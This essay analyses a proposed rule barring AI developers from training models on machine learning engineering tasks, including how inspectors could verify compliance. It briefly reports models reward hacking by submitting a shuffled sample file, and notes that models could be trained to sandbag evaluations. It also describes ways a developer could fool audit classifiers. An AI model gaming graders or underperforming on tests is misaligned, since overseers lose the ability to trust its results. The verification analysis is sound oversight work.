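Even unlimited access to an accurate score doesn't make search sufficient. In NatureBench, agents try to improve on published results from scientific papers and can check their score as often as they like. In eight-hour Malena sessions, GLM 5.2 beat the published result on 22% of 40 tasks and Kimi K3 on 27%. Many research decisions have no automatic score. An agent can't run 40 searches and pick the best research question by validation accuracy, or use a higher score to decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug.

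Searching over single files is also a poor fit for ordinary engineering. *BuggyMLE* points out that engineers inherit a repository and change one part while leaving the rest intact. Repeatedly rewriting one program doesn't involve that kind of work. This limitation applies less to Malena, where the model can create and edit many files.

### A rule that covers only training

An exclusion rule would leave all these methods available. AIDE's code is public, and anyone with access to a capable model can write a loop like Malena's. A government or developer could restrict these methods only by limiting how people use the finished model, for example by capping the computation that agents use for machine learning experiments. Such a limit would require monitoring ordinary research, which a training rule avoids.

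For short tasks with a reliable score, a company could probably make up for much of the missing practice by spending a day of computing on each task. The rule would limit agents more on projects that are slow or have no automatic score, though graded practice is also hardest to provide for such projects.

In the experiment with two copies of a model, only one of which practises machine learning tasks, researchers would overstate how much the rule reduces ability if they gave each copy a single short attempt per task. They should give both copies a good scaffold and enough time to search with it, and report the cost of each success alongside the medal rate.

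## Experiments and tasks the model generates itself

An agent that spends a day searching for a good program usually starts its next task with no memory of what it learned, but a scaffold can save the lessons from each task as notes. A model can also write new machine learning tasks, with verifiers, for its developer to use in training. Anyone with a released model's weights can train it on the tasks that the original developer left out.

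| Route | What goes in | What changes | What persists | Would an exclusion rule cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | Results of experiments that the agent runs during its work | Text that the scaffold stores | The notes, for as long as someone keeps them | No, because the weights stay the same |
| Tasks a model writes | Datasets or topics, a model to write the tasks, and computing time | The weights | Skill in every copy of the model | Yes, if the rule applies to all graded tasks, whoever wrote them |
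| Further training | Released weights, tasks and computing time | The weights of the holder's copy | A second model that has the skill | Only if the rule binds the person who holds the weights |

### Notes from earlier experiments

*Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) describes HASTE, a scaffold that keeps a folder of short text notes. After each Kaggle competition, the model reviews what it tried and writes two to five lessons. It then decides whether each lesson applies only to that competition, to one type of data such as images, or to machine learning in general. In a new competition, the agent sees the general notes and those for that competition's type of data. After a competition about telling cats from dogs, the model wrote that combining a strong model with a weaker one can make predictions worse. This note later kept the agent from making that mistake in two other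 image competitions.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 won medals in 9 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions without notes and 17 with them. It also reached its best score after an average of 7.8 rounds of refinement instead of 16.3. But the researchers reran only the 13 competitions that the agent had failed and kept the 9 medals it already had. If each failed competition had a one in four chance of success on a second try, retrying alone would have produced about three of the eight new medals. The score without notes was also low for this model. *Frontis-MA1* reports that it won 12 medals in Claude Code.

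A more controlled test used eight competitions and a fixed set of 159 notes. The agent won all eight when it saw only the relevant notes, five when it saw every note at once, and five when it saw none. Three results improved and none got worse, but if three results changed by chance, all three would be improvements one time in eight. The set included 108 notes about individual competitions, which HASTE loads when it repeats a competition, so the test may partly measure memory of the same datasets.

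Notes can also help within a single job. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* compares several ways of remembering earlier attempts. The simplest keeps the latest attempts in full and drops the oldest when space runs out. The best keeps a short digest of every attempt and lets the model reopen any of them. On 50 kernel tasks, the digests raised GPT-6 Luna's average speedup from 1.46 to 1.74. On ten Kaggle competitions, GPT-6 Sol improved only from 93.2 to 94.7, on a scale where 100 is the gold medal threshold. Every version had some memory, so these figures understate how much notes help compared with having none.

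*EdgeBench* (2026) comes closer to that comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six separate two-hour attempts. The continuous run did better, so the model was learning from its earlier results, not only benefiting from repeated tries. Memory can also hurt performance. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) describes agents that stuck with an early misjudgment because it was in their notes, or kept refining an approach when starting over would have produced a better one. When agents reused lessons from other tasks, the average score of one model, Kimi, rose, but its best score in three runs did not.

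An exclusion rule doesn't restrict what goes into the notes. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* reports that ML-Master 2.0 began with a memory built from 407 Kaggle competitions, none of them in MLE-bench. That is more than Cai and colleagues or Du and colleagues used for training. A developer could exclude those 407 competitions from reinforcement learning, have the finished model work through them, and give the resulting notes to every copy of the model.

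The notes probably can't replace most of the training, though. HASTE puts at most 4,000 characters of notes into a prompt, less than two pages. That is enough to recommend a good starting model for classifying text, but poorly suited to teaching an agent how to debug or when to stop a bad run. Gathering the notes also takes computing time, and a misleading validation score can add a false lesson to them. The agent must also be skilled enough to complete experiments before it can gather any notes.

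In the *Frontis-MA1* tests, GLM 5.2 won one more medal on average when it used lessons from public competition material together with a parallel search. The developers' own 35B model, already trained on machine learning tasks, won about two more. Such notes, like search, can add to training as well as partly replace it.

If the developer fine-tunes the model on records of these jobs, the lessons move from the notes into the weights. A rule that covers only reinforcement learning would allow this fine-tuning.

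### Tasks that a model writes

SandMLE's generated tasks were small and artificial, but models can also write tasks around real data. *MLE-Smith* (Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to turn public Kaggle datasets into competitions. One agent explores a dataset and proposes up to three tasks. For a table of hospital visits, it might propose predicting how long a patient will stay and whether the patient will return within a month. A second agent splits the data, hides the test labels, and writes the instructions and the scoring program. A third puts everything into a standard format.

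Each task then goes through three kinds of check. Ordinary programs confirm that the files are in place and the scoring code runs. A language model looks for unclear instructions and leaked answers. Finally, an agent attempts the task in up to ten steps, to confirm that it is solvable and that better methods earn higher scores. The system produced 606 verified tasks from 224 datasets, at an average cost of $0.78 each. Preparing a task took about seven minutes, and the trial run usually took less than ten minutes.

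Qiang and colleagues checked the quality of the tasks by testing eight models on 50 of them and on 50 that people had designed. The models' ratings on the two sets had a correlation of 0.98. This test is fairly easy to pass, because the models ranged from GPT-4o mini to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and almost any sensible tasks would put those two in the same order. The researchers did not train a model on their tasks.

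The *Frontis-MA1* developers did use such tasks for training. Of their 5,758 tasks, 3,362 came from the MLE-Smith pipeline, and generating these would cost about $2,600 at the price above. Most of the others came from past Kaggle competitions. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) describes a similar automated conversion, in which a program makes a new split of a finished competition's public data and writes a new scorer. The pipeline in *AI Scientist Via Synthetic Task Scaling* picks machine learning topics, proposes datasets for them and writes the code, so it doesn't need an existing competition.

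Making the verifiers reliable is harder. During early training runs for *Frontis-MA1*, small models learned to shuffle the sample submission and submit it as their answer. The developers then had another model, o3-mini, read each program before it ran, and gave a reward of −0.5 to any that cheated. Du and colleagues also automated most of their task construction, but people reviewed the results and discarded tasks with doubtful labels or scoring.

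The need for verifiers also limits which skills a developer can restore this way. In the *Frontis-MA1* collection, 87% of the tasks are classification or regression, where a program can compare predictions with hidden answers. It is harder for a model to write a verifier for choosing a research direction, or to build a realistic sandbox for repairing a training run on thousands of chips.

A rule that excludes tasks by subject would cover all of these generated tasks, unlike a rule that names particular datasets or competitions, which a model could replace with new tasks for less than a dollar each.

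### Training on predicted results

Writing a task takes much less compute than running the agent's solutions to it. One GPU can generate text for many rollouts at once, but every solution needs its own sandbox and time on a GPU. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of these runs with predictions. After the agent writes a program, a copy of the original model reads the task and the program and predicts what would happen if the program ran, including its score. The researchers call this copy a world model and keep its weights fixed during training.

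The predictions contain two kinds of error:

predicted score = true score + bias + noise

Subtracting the group's average during the update removes a bias in the world model's predictions only if the bias is the same for every rollout in the group. Suppose two programs would score 0.5 and 0.6 if they were run, and the world model predicts 0.5 and 0.9. The predictions rank the programs correctly, but they give the second program far too large an advantage.

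To correct this, the researchers run the programs in about 10% of the groups and fit a rising curve that converts predicted scores into true ones. They also give these groups up to four times the weight of the others, depending on how inaccurate the predictions are. The curve can't reverse the order of two predictions, so if the world model gives the worse program a higher score, the correction can at best make the two scores equal.

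The researchers trained two Qwen3.5 models on 45 Kaggle competitions and tested them on 14 others. Scores are average leaderboard percentiles, so a higher score means the agent beat more of the human entries.

| Source of the training scores | 4B model | GPU-hours | 9B model | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | – | 9.6 | – |
| Real runs only | 15.2 | 883 | 18.8 | 1,174 |
| Predictions only | 12.9 | 269 | 16.1 | 330 |
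| Predictions and about 10% real runs | 16.4 | 286 | 21.6 | 349 |

The combined method did slightly better than training on real runs and took about a third of the computing time. When the training scores came from predictions alone, each model gained 71% as much as it did from real runs. On DSBench, another set of Kaggle tasks, the smaller model gained 70% as much and the larger 56%.

The world model was a copy of the model in training, so it could not pass on knowledge from a stronger one. Much of the gain must therefore have come from knowledge the model already had but was not using well. This supports the view that reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing machine learning skill, at least in small models on Kaggle tasks.

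These are still machine learning tasks, so an exclusion rule would cover them. But most of the training no longer needs a sandbox with a GPU, so software that looks for GPU requests could miss it.

### Problems a model sets itself

MLE-Smith's designers supplied the datasets and asked for machine learning tasks, but other methods let the model choose its own problems. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, give Absolute Zero and Self-Challenging Agents as examples. The model learns from the tasks it generates and may also get better at generating them. According to Qiang and colleagues, Self-Challenging Agents write and solve coding tasks that include their own checks.

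A self-set problem can be very simple. The model might write a short program and an input for it, then have another copy of itself predict the output. Running the program gives the right answer, so nobody has to supply any data. The copy that sets the problems needs a reward too. Problems that the solver always or never gets right provide no training signal, so a natural choice would be

reward for setting a problem = q × (1 − q)

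where q is the share of attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time.

Nobody appears to have published a count of how often a model's self-generated problems drift toward machine learning when the developer has supplied no machine learning tasks. This reward doesn't favour any subject, but the model draws its ideas from pretraining, which includes a great deal of machine learning code, so some of its problems would probably involve machine learning from the start. Weston and Foerster list diversity as an open issue for self-set tasks. A model that finds one rewarding kind of problem might keep producing variations of it, and that kind could be sorting puzzles as easily as training loops.

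The machine learning engineering that the model could practise would depend heavily on the sandbox. With no GPU, no datasets and a limit of a few seconds, the model could set itself problems about fitting a line to ten points but could not practise training a useful image classifier. It could practise that if the sandbox had PyTorch and an hour of GPU time.

Machine learning problems might matter even if they were a small share of the problems a model set itself. If they made up 1% of 100,000 problems, the model would practise on 1,000 of them, more than the 848 in SandMLE's training set, though tiny problems would presumably teach it less. To comply with an exclusion rule, the developer would have to classify each problem before training the model on it, and would also see from the classifications whether the share was rising.

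Task generation is easier to control when the developer chooses the source material. *SWE-smith* introduces bugs into existing Python projects so that some of their tests fail, and the agent has to fix the bugs. It produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects. A developer could check the 128 projects and exclude PyTorch and similar libraries, although the remaining projects might still contain some machine learning code.

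### Retraining a released model

Someone who wants to train a released model on the excluded tasks can start with the *Frontis-MA1* release, which includes 26,259 worked examples, complete data for 1,415 tasks, scripts for preparing and scoring 4,343 more, and the training code. Stronger models produced most of the examples.

The cost of the job depends mainly on the size of the model and how long the tasks take to run. The table gives estimates for 1,000 tasks with eight rollouts each. The total of 8,000 rollouts is smaller than in Surge AI's run on the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.7 Code. Brilliantov and colleagues give prices of about $1 to $3.50 an hour for an A100 GPU, and newer chips would cost more.

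| Part of the job | Assumption | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing 1,000 tasks | MLE-Smith's average cost | – | $780 |
| Running solutions to small synthetic tasks | 20 steps of 14 seconds per rollout | 620 | $620 to $2,200 |
| Running solutions to full-size Kaggle tasks instead | 20 steps of 196 seconds per rollout | 8,700 | $8,700 to $30,000 |
| Generating rollouts and updating a trillion-weight model | 64 GPUs for a week | 10,750 | $11,000 to $38,000 |

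The week in the last row is a guess, and the table leaves out salaries and failed runs. Still, the total is probably tens of thousands of dollars for a very large model and perhaps a few thousand for a small one. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues used 1,174 GPU-hours for their entire 9B run with real execution, which would cost between $1,200 and $4,100.

The run need not take long either. In *Frontis-MA1*, one round of 256 programs took an average of 97 minutes when the trainer waited for the slowest program, and 51 minutes when it used each group of programs as soon as it was ready. At the faster rate, 100 rounds would take about three and a half days.

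Training on general agent tasks, which an exclusion rule allows, makes this job easier. Before a Kaggle agent can learn which methods work best, it has to load the data, write a program, run it, fix the errors and save its predictions in the right format. If it gets each of these five steps right 60% of the time, it finishes only 8% of its attempts. At 90%, it finishes 59%. A good general agent therefore gets useful scores almost immediately, so more of the training can go toward the machine learning itself.

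Fewer groups of rollouts also end in a tie. If general practice raises the success rate on a pass-or-fail task from 1% to 10%, the trainer needs about 1,800 groups of eight rollouts, instead of 13,000, to collect 1,000 useful ones.

The results from Yang, Sarwar and colleagues fit this account. With real runs, their 9B model improved by 15.9 points on tabular competitions, where it started at 17.4, but by only 2.5 points on image competitions, where it started at 3.4. Image tasks may be harder to learn, so this is suggestive at best. When a model starts with too little ability, demonstrations can help. Yu and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash attempt each of their 80 training tasks 100 times with hints, and fine-tuned their models on the better attempts. This fine-tuning gave their 35B model about a quarter of its total gain before reinforcement learning began.

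Safeguards against fine-tuning would probably not prevent any of this, because the model already has the knowledge from pretraining and only needs practice using it.

A developer that had accepted the rule would break it by retraining its own model in this way. The rule would constrain others only if the law extended it to them or the developer kept the weights secret. If the developer released the weights of a strong general agent, a university group or a small company could therefore afford to undo much of the exclusion for Kaggle-style work.

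Practice on large training runs would be much more expensive. If each rollout needed 100 GPUs for a day, 8,000 rollouts would take 19 million GPU-hours and cost $19 million to $67 million. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies could pay for that, and a rule would be most likely to bind those leading companies.

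## Checking that a developer left the tasks out

A company that secretly broke an exclusion rule would gain an advantage over rivals that followed it, so governments and competitors would probably want an inspector to check. The inspector would have to establish that:

- the developer's list of training environments is complete
- the developer has classified every environment on the list correctly
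- the model that staff and customers use came from the training run that used this list

A developer could give an inspector an accurate list of 100,000 coding environments and also train on 1,000 that it left off the list. It could describe a Kaggle competition as a data-processing exercise. It could also show the inspector a compliant model and then train that model for another week.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking that what a developer declares is true and within the rules from checking that it isn't using AI chips for anything undeclared. The paper considers projects that use thousands of chips for months, but training on machine learning tasks can be much smaller. Surge AI trained a trillion-parameter model on 64 GPUs, and a hidden run of that size would be easy to overlook.

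### Why reinforcement learning is harder to audit than text

A pretraining corpus is a fixed collection of files, so the developer can compute a hash of it before training and give the hash to an inspector. A hash is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character in the files. The inspector can later use the hash to confirm that the files are the same, and search them for machine learning papers.

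In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own rollouts, which are generated during training and depend on the weights at that moment, on chance, and on how the sandbox responds. An inspector who has only the environments therefore can't see the rollouts that changed the model. Rollouts take little space to store. Surge's run produced about 13,800 of them, and even if each contained 130,000 tokens, the text would take up less than 10 GB. It is harder to prove that the stored rollouts are genuine and that none are missing.

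Environments are also programs, and one program can produce many tasks. *TRON* (2026) describes 520 programs that generate visual reasoning problems from random seeds at several levels of difficulty. A developer could write a similar program for spreadsheet tasks, with a setting that switches the task from adding up a column to training a model that predicts it. An environment can also download its data and instructions when a rollout begins. If the setting or the download is stored outside the program, changing it doesn't change the program's hash. The inspector would therefore need a record of the settings, the seed and everything downloaded for each rollout.

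### Six mechanisms from Scher's catalogue

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance with a halt to frontier AI research. The table shows six that could help with an exclusion rule. The precedents and weaknesses come from Scher, except the weakness for whistleblowers, which comes from Baker and colleagues.

| Mechanism | What it could show | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data review | Whether the declared environments and rollouts include machine learning tasks | Developers already filter their data, usually without an outside check | Methods for proving which data a developer used need more research |
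| Automated code review | Whether code for training or environments contains excluded work | Software that scans code for bugs and security flaws | It is hard to prove that every review takes place, and someone could trick the AI reviewer |
| Resident auditors | Whether daily work matches the records | The US nuclear regulator has stationed inspectors at every plant since 1978 | Companies would probably accept record-keeping more readily |
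| Signed attestations | Which employees vouch for compliance | US executives must certify their company's accounts | Ineffective against a highly competent violator |
| Whistleblowers | Hidden tasks, training runs or models | A US financial regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Tests for unexplained capability gains | Whether a model has improved more than its declared training would explain | None given | Nobody can reliably predict how much a given training run should improve a model |

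Whistleblowers are probably the best protection against an incomplete list. People have to obtain the hidden tasks, set up the sandboxes and start the run, and any of them could report it. The American whistleblower programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010, so large rewards are realistic. Signed attestations could make reports more likely, because an employee under pressure to sign a false statement might report it instead. Scher suggests signatures from five or more employees in different divisions. This protection would weaken as AI agents take over the work. MLE-Smith already produces a machine learning task for less than a dollar without a human author.

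Resident auditors could ask about things the documents don't explain, such as why a coding project needs so many GPUs, but they would also see trade secrets. Automated review could reduce that exposure if it were designed, as Scher suggests, to report only findings about compliance. For an exclusion rule, it might report that an environment involves training an image classifier, without revealing the code.

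### Sorting 100,000 environments

Suppose a collection has 100,000 environments, 2% of which contain machine learning engineering tasks. The inspector runs a classifier that flags 95% of those environments (its recall) and wrongly flags 3% of the others (its false positive rate).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning engineering | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Other tasks | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |
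| Total | 4,840 | 95,160 | 100,000 |

Only 39% of the flagged environments are machine learning engineering, so people would have to read all 4,840. At 20 minutes each, this would take one person about 1,600 hours, or 40 working weeks, which a government could easily afford. The number of flags alone is weak evidence of whether the developer complied, because a collection with no machine learning tasks would still produce 3,000 flags.

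The 100 missed tasks could matter a good deal, since Yu and colleagues substantially raised their model's success rate with only 80. The inspector could look for missed tasks by reading a random sample of the unflagged environments. About one in 950 of them is a machine learning engineering task, so a sample of 1,000 has a 65% chance of including at least one. A 95% chance requires a sample of about 2,850, which is still less reading than the flagged environments require.

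This calculation assumes that the developer isn't trying to evade the classifier. A dishonest developer could build a similar classifier, rewrite its machine learning tasks until that classifier no longer flagged them, and then submit the list. If recall fell to 50%, the inspector would miss 1,000 tasks.

Baker and colleagues suggest a further check, data tracing, in which the developer shows where a random sample of its data came from. A company that sells environments could confirm what it supplied, and the developer could hand over the program used to generate any generated tasks. This check also has limits, because the supplier might be helping the developer cheat.

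### Proving which data produced a model

Even a perfectly classified list of tasks doesn't help if the developer trained on something else. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a "proof of training data" as a procedure that lets a developer convince an outsider that particular data produced a set of weights. The developer hands over the data, the training code and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

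The developer first hashes the dataset and uses the hash to choose the random starting weights and shuffle the examples. Changing one character of the data would produce a completely different order. This prevents a developer that has trained on forbidden data from constructing a harmless dataset that appears to lead to the same weights.

The inspector then checks whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. A model predicts a passage unusually well right after training on it, which Choi and colleagues measure as

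memorization of a passage = average loss on unseen passages − loss on this passage

Loss is the model's prediction error. If the average loss on unseen passages is 3.2 and the loss on a given passage is 3.0, memorization of that passage is 0.2. If the developer's training record is accurate, memorization of a passage tends to peak at the first checkpoint after the model trains on it. Finally, the inspector repeats the training between a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and compares the resulting weights with the developer's.

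Choi and colleagues tested these checks mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Checking memorization on 1% of the data would add about 1.3% to the computation used for training, not counting any repeated training. The checks detected records that joined two runs and records with invented checkpoints.

Secretly adding data is the violation that matters most for an exclusion rule, and it is harder to catch. The inspector cannot test whether the model memorized data that the developer has hidden. Repeating the training revealed an addition even when the researchers had added only 5% computer code to one segment of the run, but the inspector has to pick the right segment. Repeating two of 18 segments at random has an 11% chance of including one with hidden data if there is only one such segment, and a 76% chance if there are nine. An unusually large change in the weights can indicate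 which segment to repeat, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection.

Several later projects improve parts of this procedure. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) shows how to make training exactly repeatable across three types of GPU, which normally round numbers slightly differently. If a rerun should match exactly, a developer can't pass off the effect of hidden data as rounding error. The largest model tested had only 117 million weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that every batch came from a dataset fixed in advance. The proof doesn't reveal the batches, and the inspector would still need to know that the dataset contained no machine learning tasks.

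### Extending the proof to reinforcement learning

Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because a developer cannot fix the order of data that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues see the same obstacle. They suggest that inspectors might instead check that the developer isn't generating the data in a way that enables cheating, but they offer no tested method.

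Some of the necessary tools already work, however. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, trained a 32-billion-weight model using rollouts from computers that outsiders contributed. They could not trust these computers, so they checked the rollouts in two ways:

- Each computer selected its tasks with a seed calculated from its address, the training step and its number of submissions. A validator could repeat the selection and confirm that the computer had not picked easy tasks.
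- Each computer submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens. A validator could recompute the fingerprints from the finished text, up to 100 times faster than the computer had written it, and confirm that the rollout came from the right weights.

The fingerprints slowed rollout generation by only about 1%. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the fingerprinting method, reports that it detected every unauthorised change to the model, prompt or numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

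A developer under an exclusion rule could combine these tools by giving the inspector a hash of all its environments before training, choosing tasks with an agreed seed, and keeping every checkpoint and every rollout with its fingerprint. The inspector could then recompute every update from the stored rollouts and would not have to guess which segments to check. Generating rollouts took most of the computing power in INTELLECT-2, so recomputing every update in a run like that should take less than half the computing power of the original training.

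The inspector would also have to read the training code, because it could ignore the supposed training and overwrite the weights with numbers hidden in the data, a trick Baker and colleagues describe. Replaying the environments can be difficult too, since a verifier that times a GPU kernel, for example, gives a slightly different score on every run. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) reports successful replays of reinforcement learning runs, with a chain of hashes protecting the records, but on toy problems such as balancing a simulated pole.

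The inspector could check that the model in use came from the training run by comparing fingerprints of its answers with those of the final checkpoint. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest secure hardware that would confirm which weights and code are running, though they doubt that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state. Both methods can only check models that the inspector knows about. A developer could defeat the purpose of the rule by selling the compliant model while its own researchers use a secret copy that has been trained further.

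### Traces of particular tasks in the weights

An inspector who distrusts the records could look for evidence in the model itself. Methods designed for pretraining data check whether a model predicts a text unusually well. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) found that such methods did little better than guessing on reinforcement learning data. In *LaRA* (2026), Gwak, Kwak and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning rewarding whole attempts instead of training the model to reproduce a fixed text. They got better results by examining the model's internal calculations.

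Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, compared models before and after training. For each problem, they measured how much the model's success rate and token probabilities changed. Given one mathematics problem from the training set and one from outside it, their method picked out the training problem about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for tool-use tasks. With a threshold that wrongly flagged only one in a thousand unused problems, the method identified 7% to 15% of the mathematics problems used in training.

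This would be weak evidence about an exclusion. The inspector needs the exact tasks to test and a copy of the model from before the training, so they could check for well-known Kaggle competitions but not for private ones. The evidence also built up gradually as the model practised the same problems up to 60 times, whereas Surge went through its collection only about once. False alarms mostly involved easy problems on which the model had improved by practising others, so transfer from permitted tasks could look like a violation.

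### GPUs and running time as signs

Machine learning tasks often need hardware that other coding tasks don't. To train CUDA Agent, Dai and colleagues set aside 128 NVIDIA GPUs for checking and timing kernels, and compiled the kernels on separate CPUs. An auditor who found a pool of GPUs connected to the sandboxes could ask which environments used it.

The table compares typical tasks. The times for full-size and small machine learning tasks are the averages from SandMLE, and the other entries are rough expectations.

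| Task | GPU in the sandbox? | Time to run the code once |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a bug | No | Seconds |
| Full-size Kaggle competition | Usually | 196 seconds |
| Small synthetic machine learning task | Often unnecessary | 14 seconds |
| Speeding up a GPU kernel | Yes | Milliseconds |
| Rendering an animation | Usually | Minutes |
| Compiling a very large program | No | Minutes |

A search for GPUs or long running times would therefore flag some harmless graphics and compilation tasks and miss many small machine learning tasks. The tiny datasets that made training practical for Zhou and colleagues also make the tasks harder to detect, since an ordinary processor can train a simple model on them in seconds. The absence of GPUs would be better evidence that the developer had left out kernel tasks, because the verifier has to time each kernel on a real chip.

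Power use can help identify what the GPUs are doing. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine measurements per second, including power, temperature and memory use, from GPUs doing many kinds of work. Training requires an extra calculation to work out how to change the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as running the model. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and a false positive rate of 3.06%. On the most difficult disguised workloads, accuracy was between 43% and 87%.

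On the developer's main cluster, this method would only confirm that the developer was training a model, which it does openly. The method would be more useful on the sandbox GPUs, where a compliant developer has little reason to train anything. Even there, 10,000 harmless jobs would produce about 300 false alarms. The measurements also can't identify the task. The chips would need protection against tampering because the developer controls the software that runs on them.

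### Why testing the finished model is not enough

If an inspector tests the finished model on machine learning engineering, a high score doesn't prove a violation, since general coding practice might produce the same result. Suppose one developer in ten cheats, and that 30% of cheating developers' models and 20% of honest developers' models have a medal rate of about 60%. An inspector who sees that rate should raise the estimated probability that the developer cheated from 10% to only 14%.

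Scher proposed testing for unexplained gains during a halt, when models should not be improving. Under an exclusion rule, developers would keep training and improving their models, so an inspector would have to estimate how much of the improvement came from permitted tasks. Training two copies of a model, one with machine learning tasks and one without, would give a useful baseline, but the result might not hold for the next model or a different collection of tasks.

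A low score doesn't prove compliance either, because a test shows only that a model can do at least this well with a particular scaffold and budget. GLM 5.2, for example, won many more medals in a 24-hour session than in a single attempt. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call a model's absolute ceiling "an increasingly elusive target" and describe a shift toward asking what a user with given resources could get the model to do in a given time. A leading AI company has far more computing power than most inspectors, so its researchers might get much better results from the same model. Models are also becoming better at recognising tests, and a dishonest developer could train one to perform badly on them.

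Benchmark scores may also poorly reflect how much research AI is automating in practice. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies confidentially report other figures to governments, such as how they divide their computing power and how much of their research spending goes to computing instead of staff. These reports could help governments judge whether an exclusion was slowing automation, but not whether a developer had complied with it, because a compliant developer could still automate its research quickly by other means.

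Tests can still help an inspector decide where to look. If a new model's coding scores rose by 3 points but its medal rate rose by 25, the inspector would have good reason to recompute that model's updates and interview the people who trained it.

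## What an exclusion would cost, and the case for and against it

An exclusion rule would make agents worse at machine learning for every customer, including hospitals and safety researchers, and AI companies would lose some of the help they now get from their own models. Paying inspectors would be a small expense compared with these losses.

### How much AI companies rely on their models

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its researchers' coding agents were running for about 25 hours for every eight-hour workday of human labour, or roughly one agent working around the clock for each researcher. Before June, the agents' total running time was below the humans'. The median researcher now uses more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest users more than $7,000.

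Running time measures effort, not results. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had many more chips than in 2025. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI says it has nevertheless reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Noam Brown, a senior researcher there, told The Information that GPT-5.6 was preferable to a human intern for most tasks.

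In March, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Such surveys are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised one in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its sample size and the framing of its questions. In METR's (2026) own survey of AI users, the median participant reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

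The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimates that Anthropic's benchmark scores have recently grown 1.9 times as fast as the earlier trend, which includes the effect of causes other than AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). METR's estimate of 1.9 falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

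### What customers and safety researchers would lose

Suppose a hospital has a model that predicts which patients will miss appointments. When the hospital starts sending text reminders, patients behave differently and the predictions get worse, so somebody has to retrain the model. A bank has the same problem when fraudsters change their methods, and a laboratory has it when a new microscope produces slightly different images. An organisation without a machine learning engineer could give this work to an agent.

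An agent that had never practised machine learning engineering could still do much of it, but less reliably. If its success rate were 50% instead of 70%, it would need an average of 2 attempts per success instead of 1.4. Brilliantov and colleagues estimate that a day on a GPU costs $24 to $85, so if each attempt took a day, the extra attempts would cost the hospital an average of less than $50 in GPU time per success.

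Unnoticed mistakes could do more harm. If records from the same patient end up in both the training and validation data, the model will look more accurate than it is, and a hospital without a specialist may use it. Training agents on graded engineering tasks discourages this mistake, because the agent's score drops when the verifier tests the model on patients who weren't in the training data.

The exclusion would probably burden a frontier developer more than a hospital. An agent that hasn't practiced these tasks can compensate by making repeated attempts, which takes little compute on the hospital's short task but a lot on experiments that occupy 1,000 GPUs.

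Excluding kernel tasks would be costly for anyone who pays for GPUs. If a better-trained agent could cut GPU time by 10%, a company that spends $10 million a year on computing would forgo $1 million in annual savings. But a frontier developer could put the same savings into a larger training run. Willison quotes Anthropic's expectation that Claude will eventually discover compute multipliers "entirely by itself". An exclusion would make it harder for both companies to reduce their computing costs.

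Safety researchers might lose the most, because much of their work consists of machine learning experiments. In April, Anthropic published a project in which agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score this kind of supervision by the share of a performance gap that it closes:

gap recovered = (strong model's score under weak supervision − weak supervisor's score) / (strong model's score with correct answers − weak supervisor's score)

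In about a week, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's score and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. If the weak supervisor scored 60 and the strong model 80, those results would be scores of 64.6 and 79.4. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but humans chose the problem and the scoring method. The agents' result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

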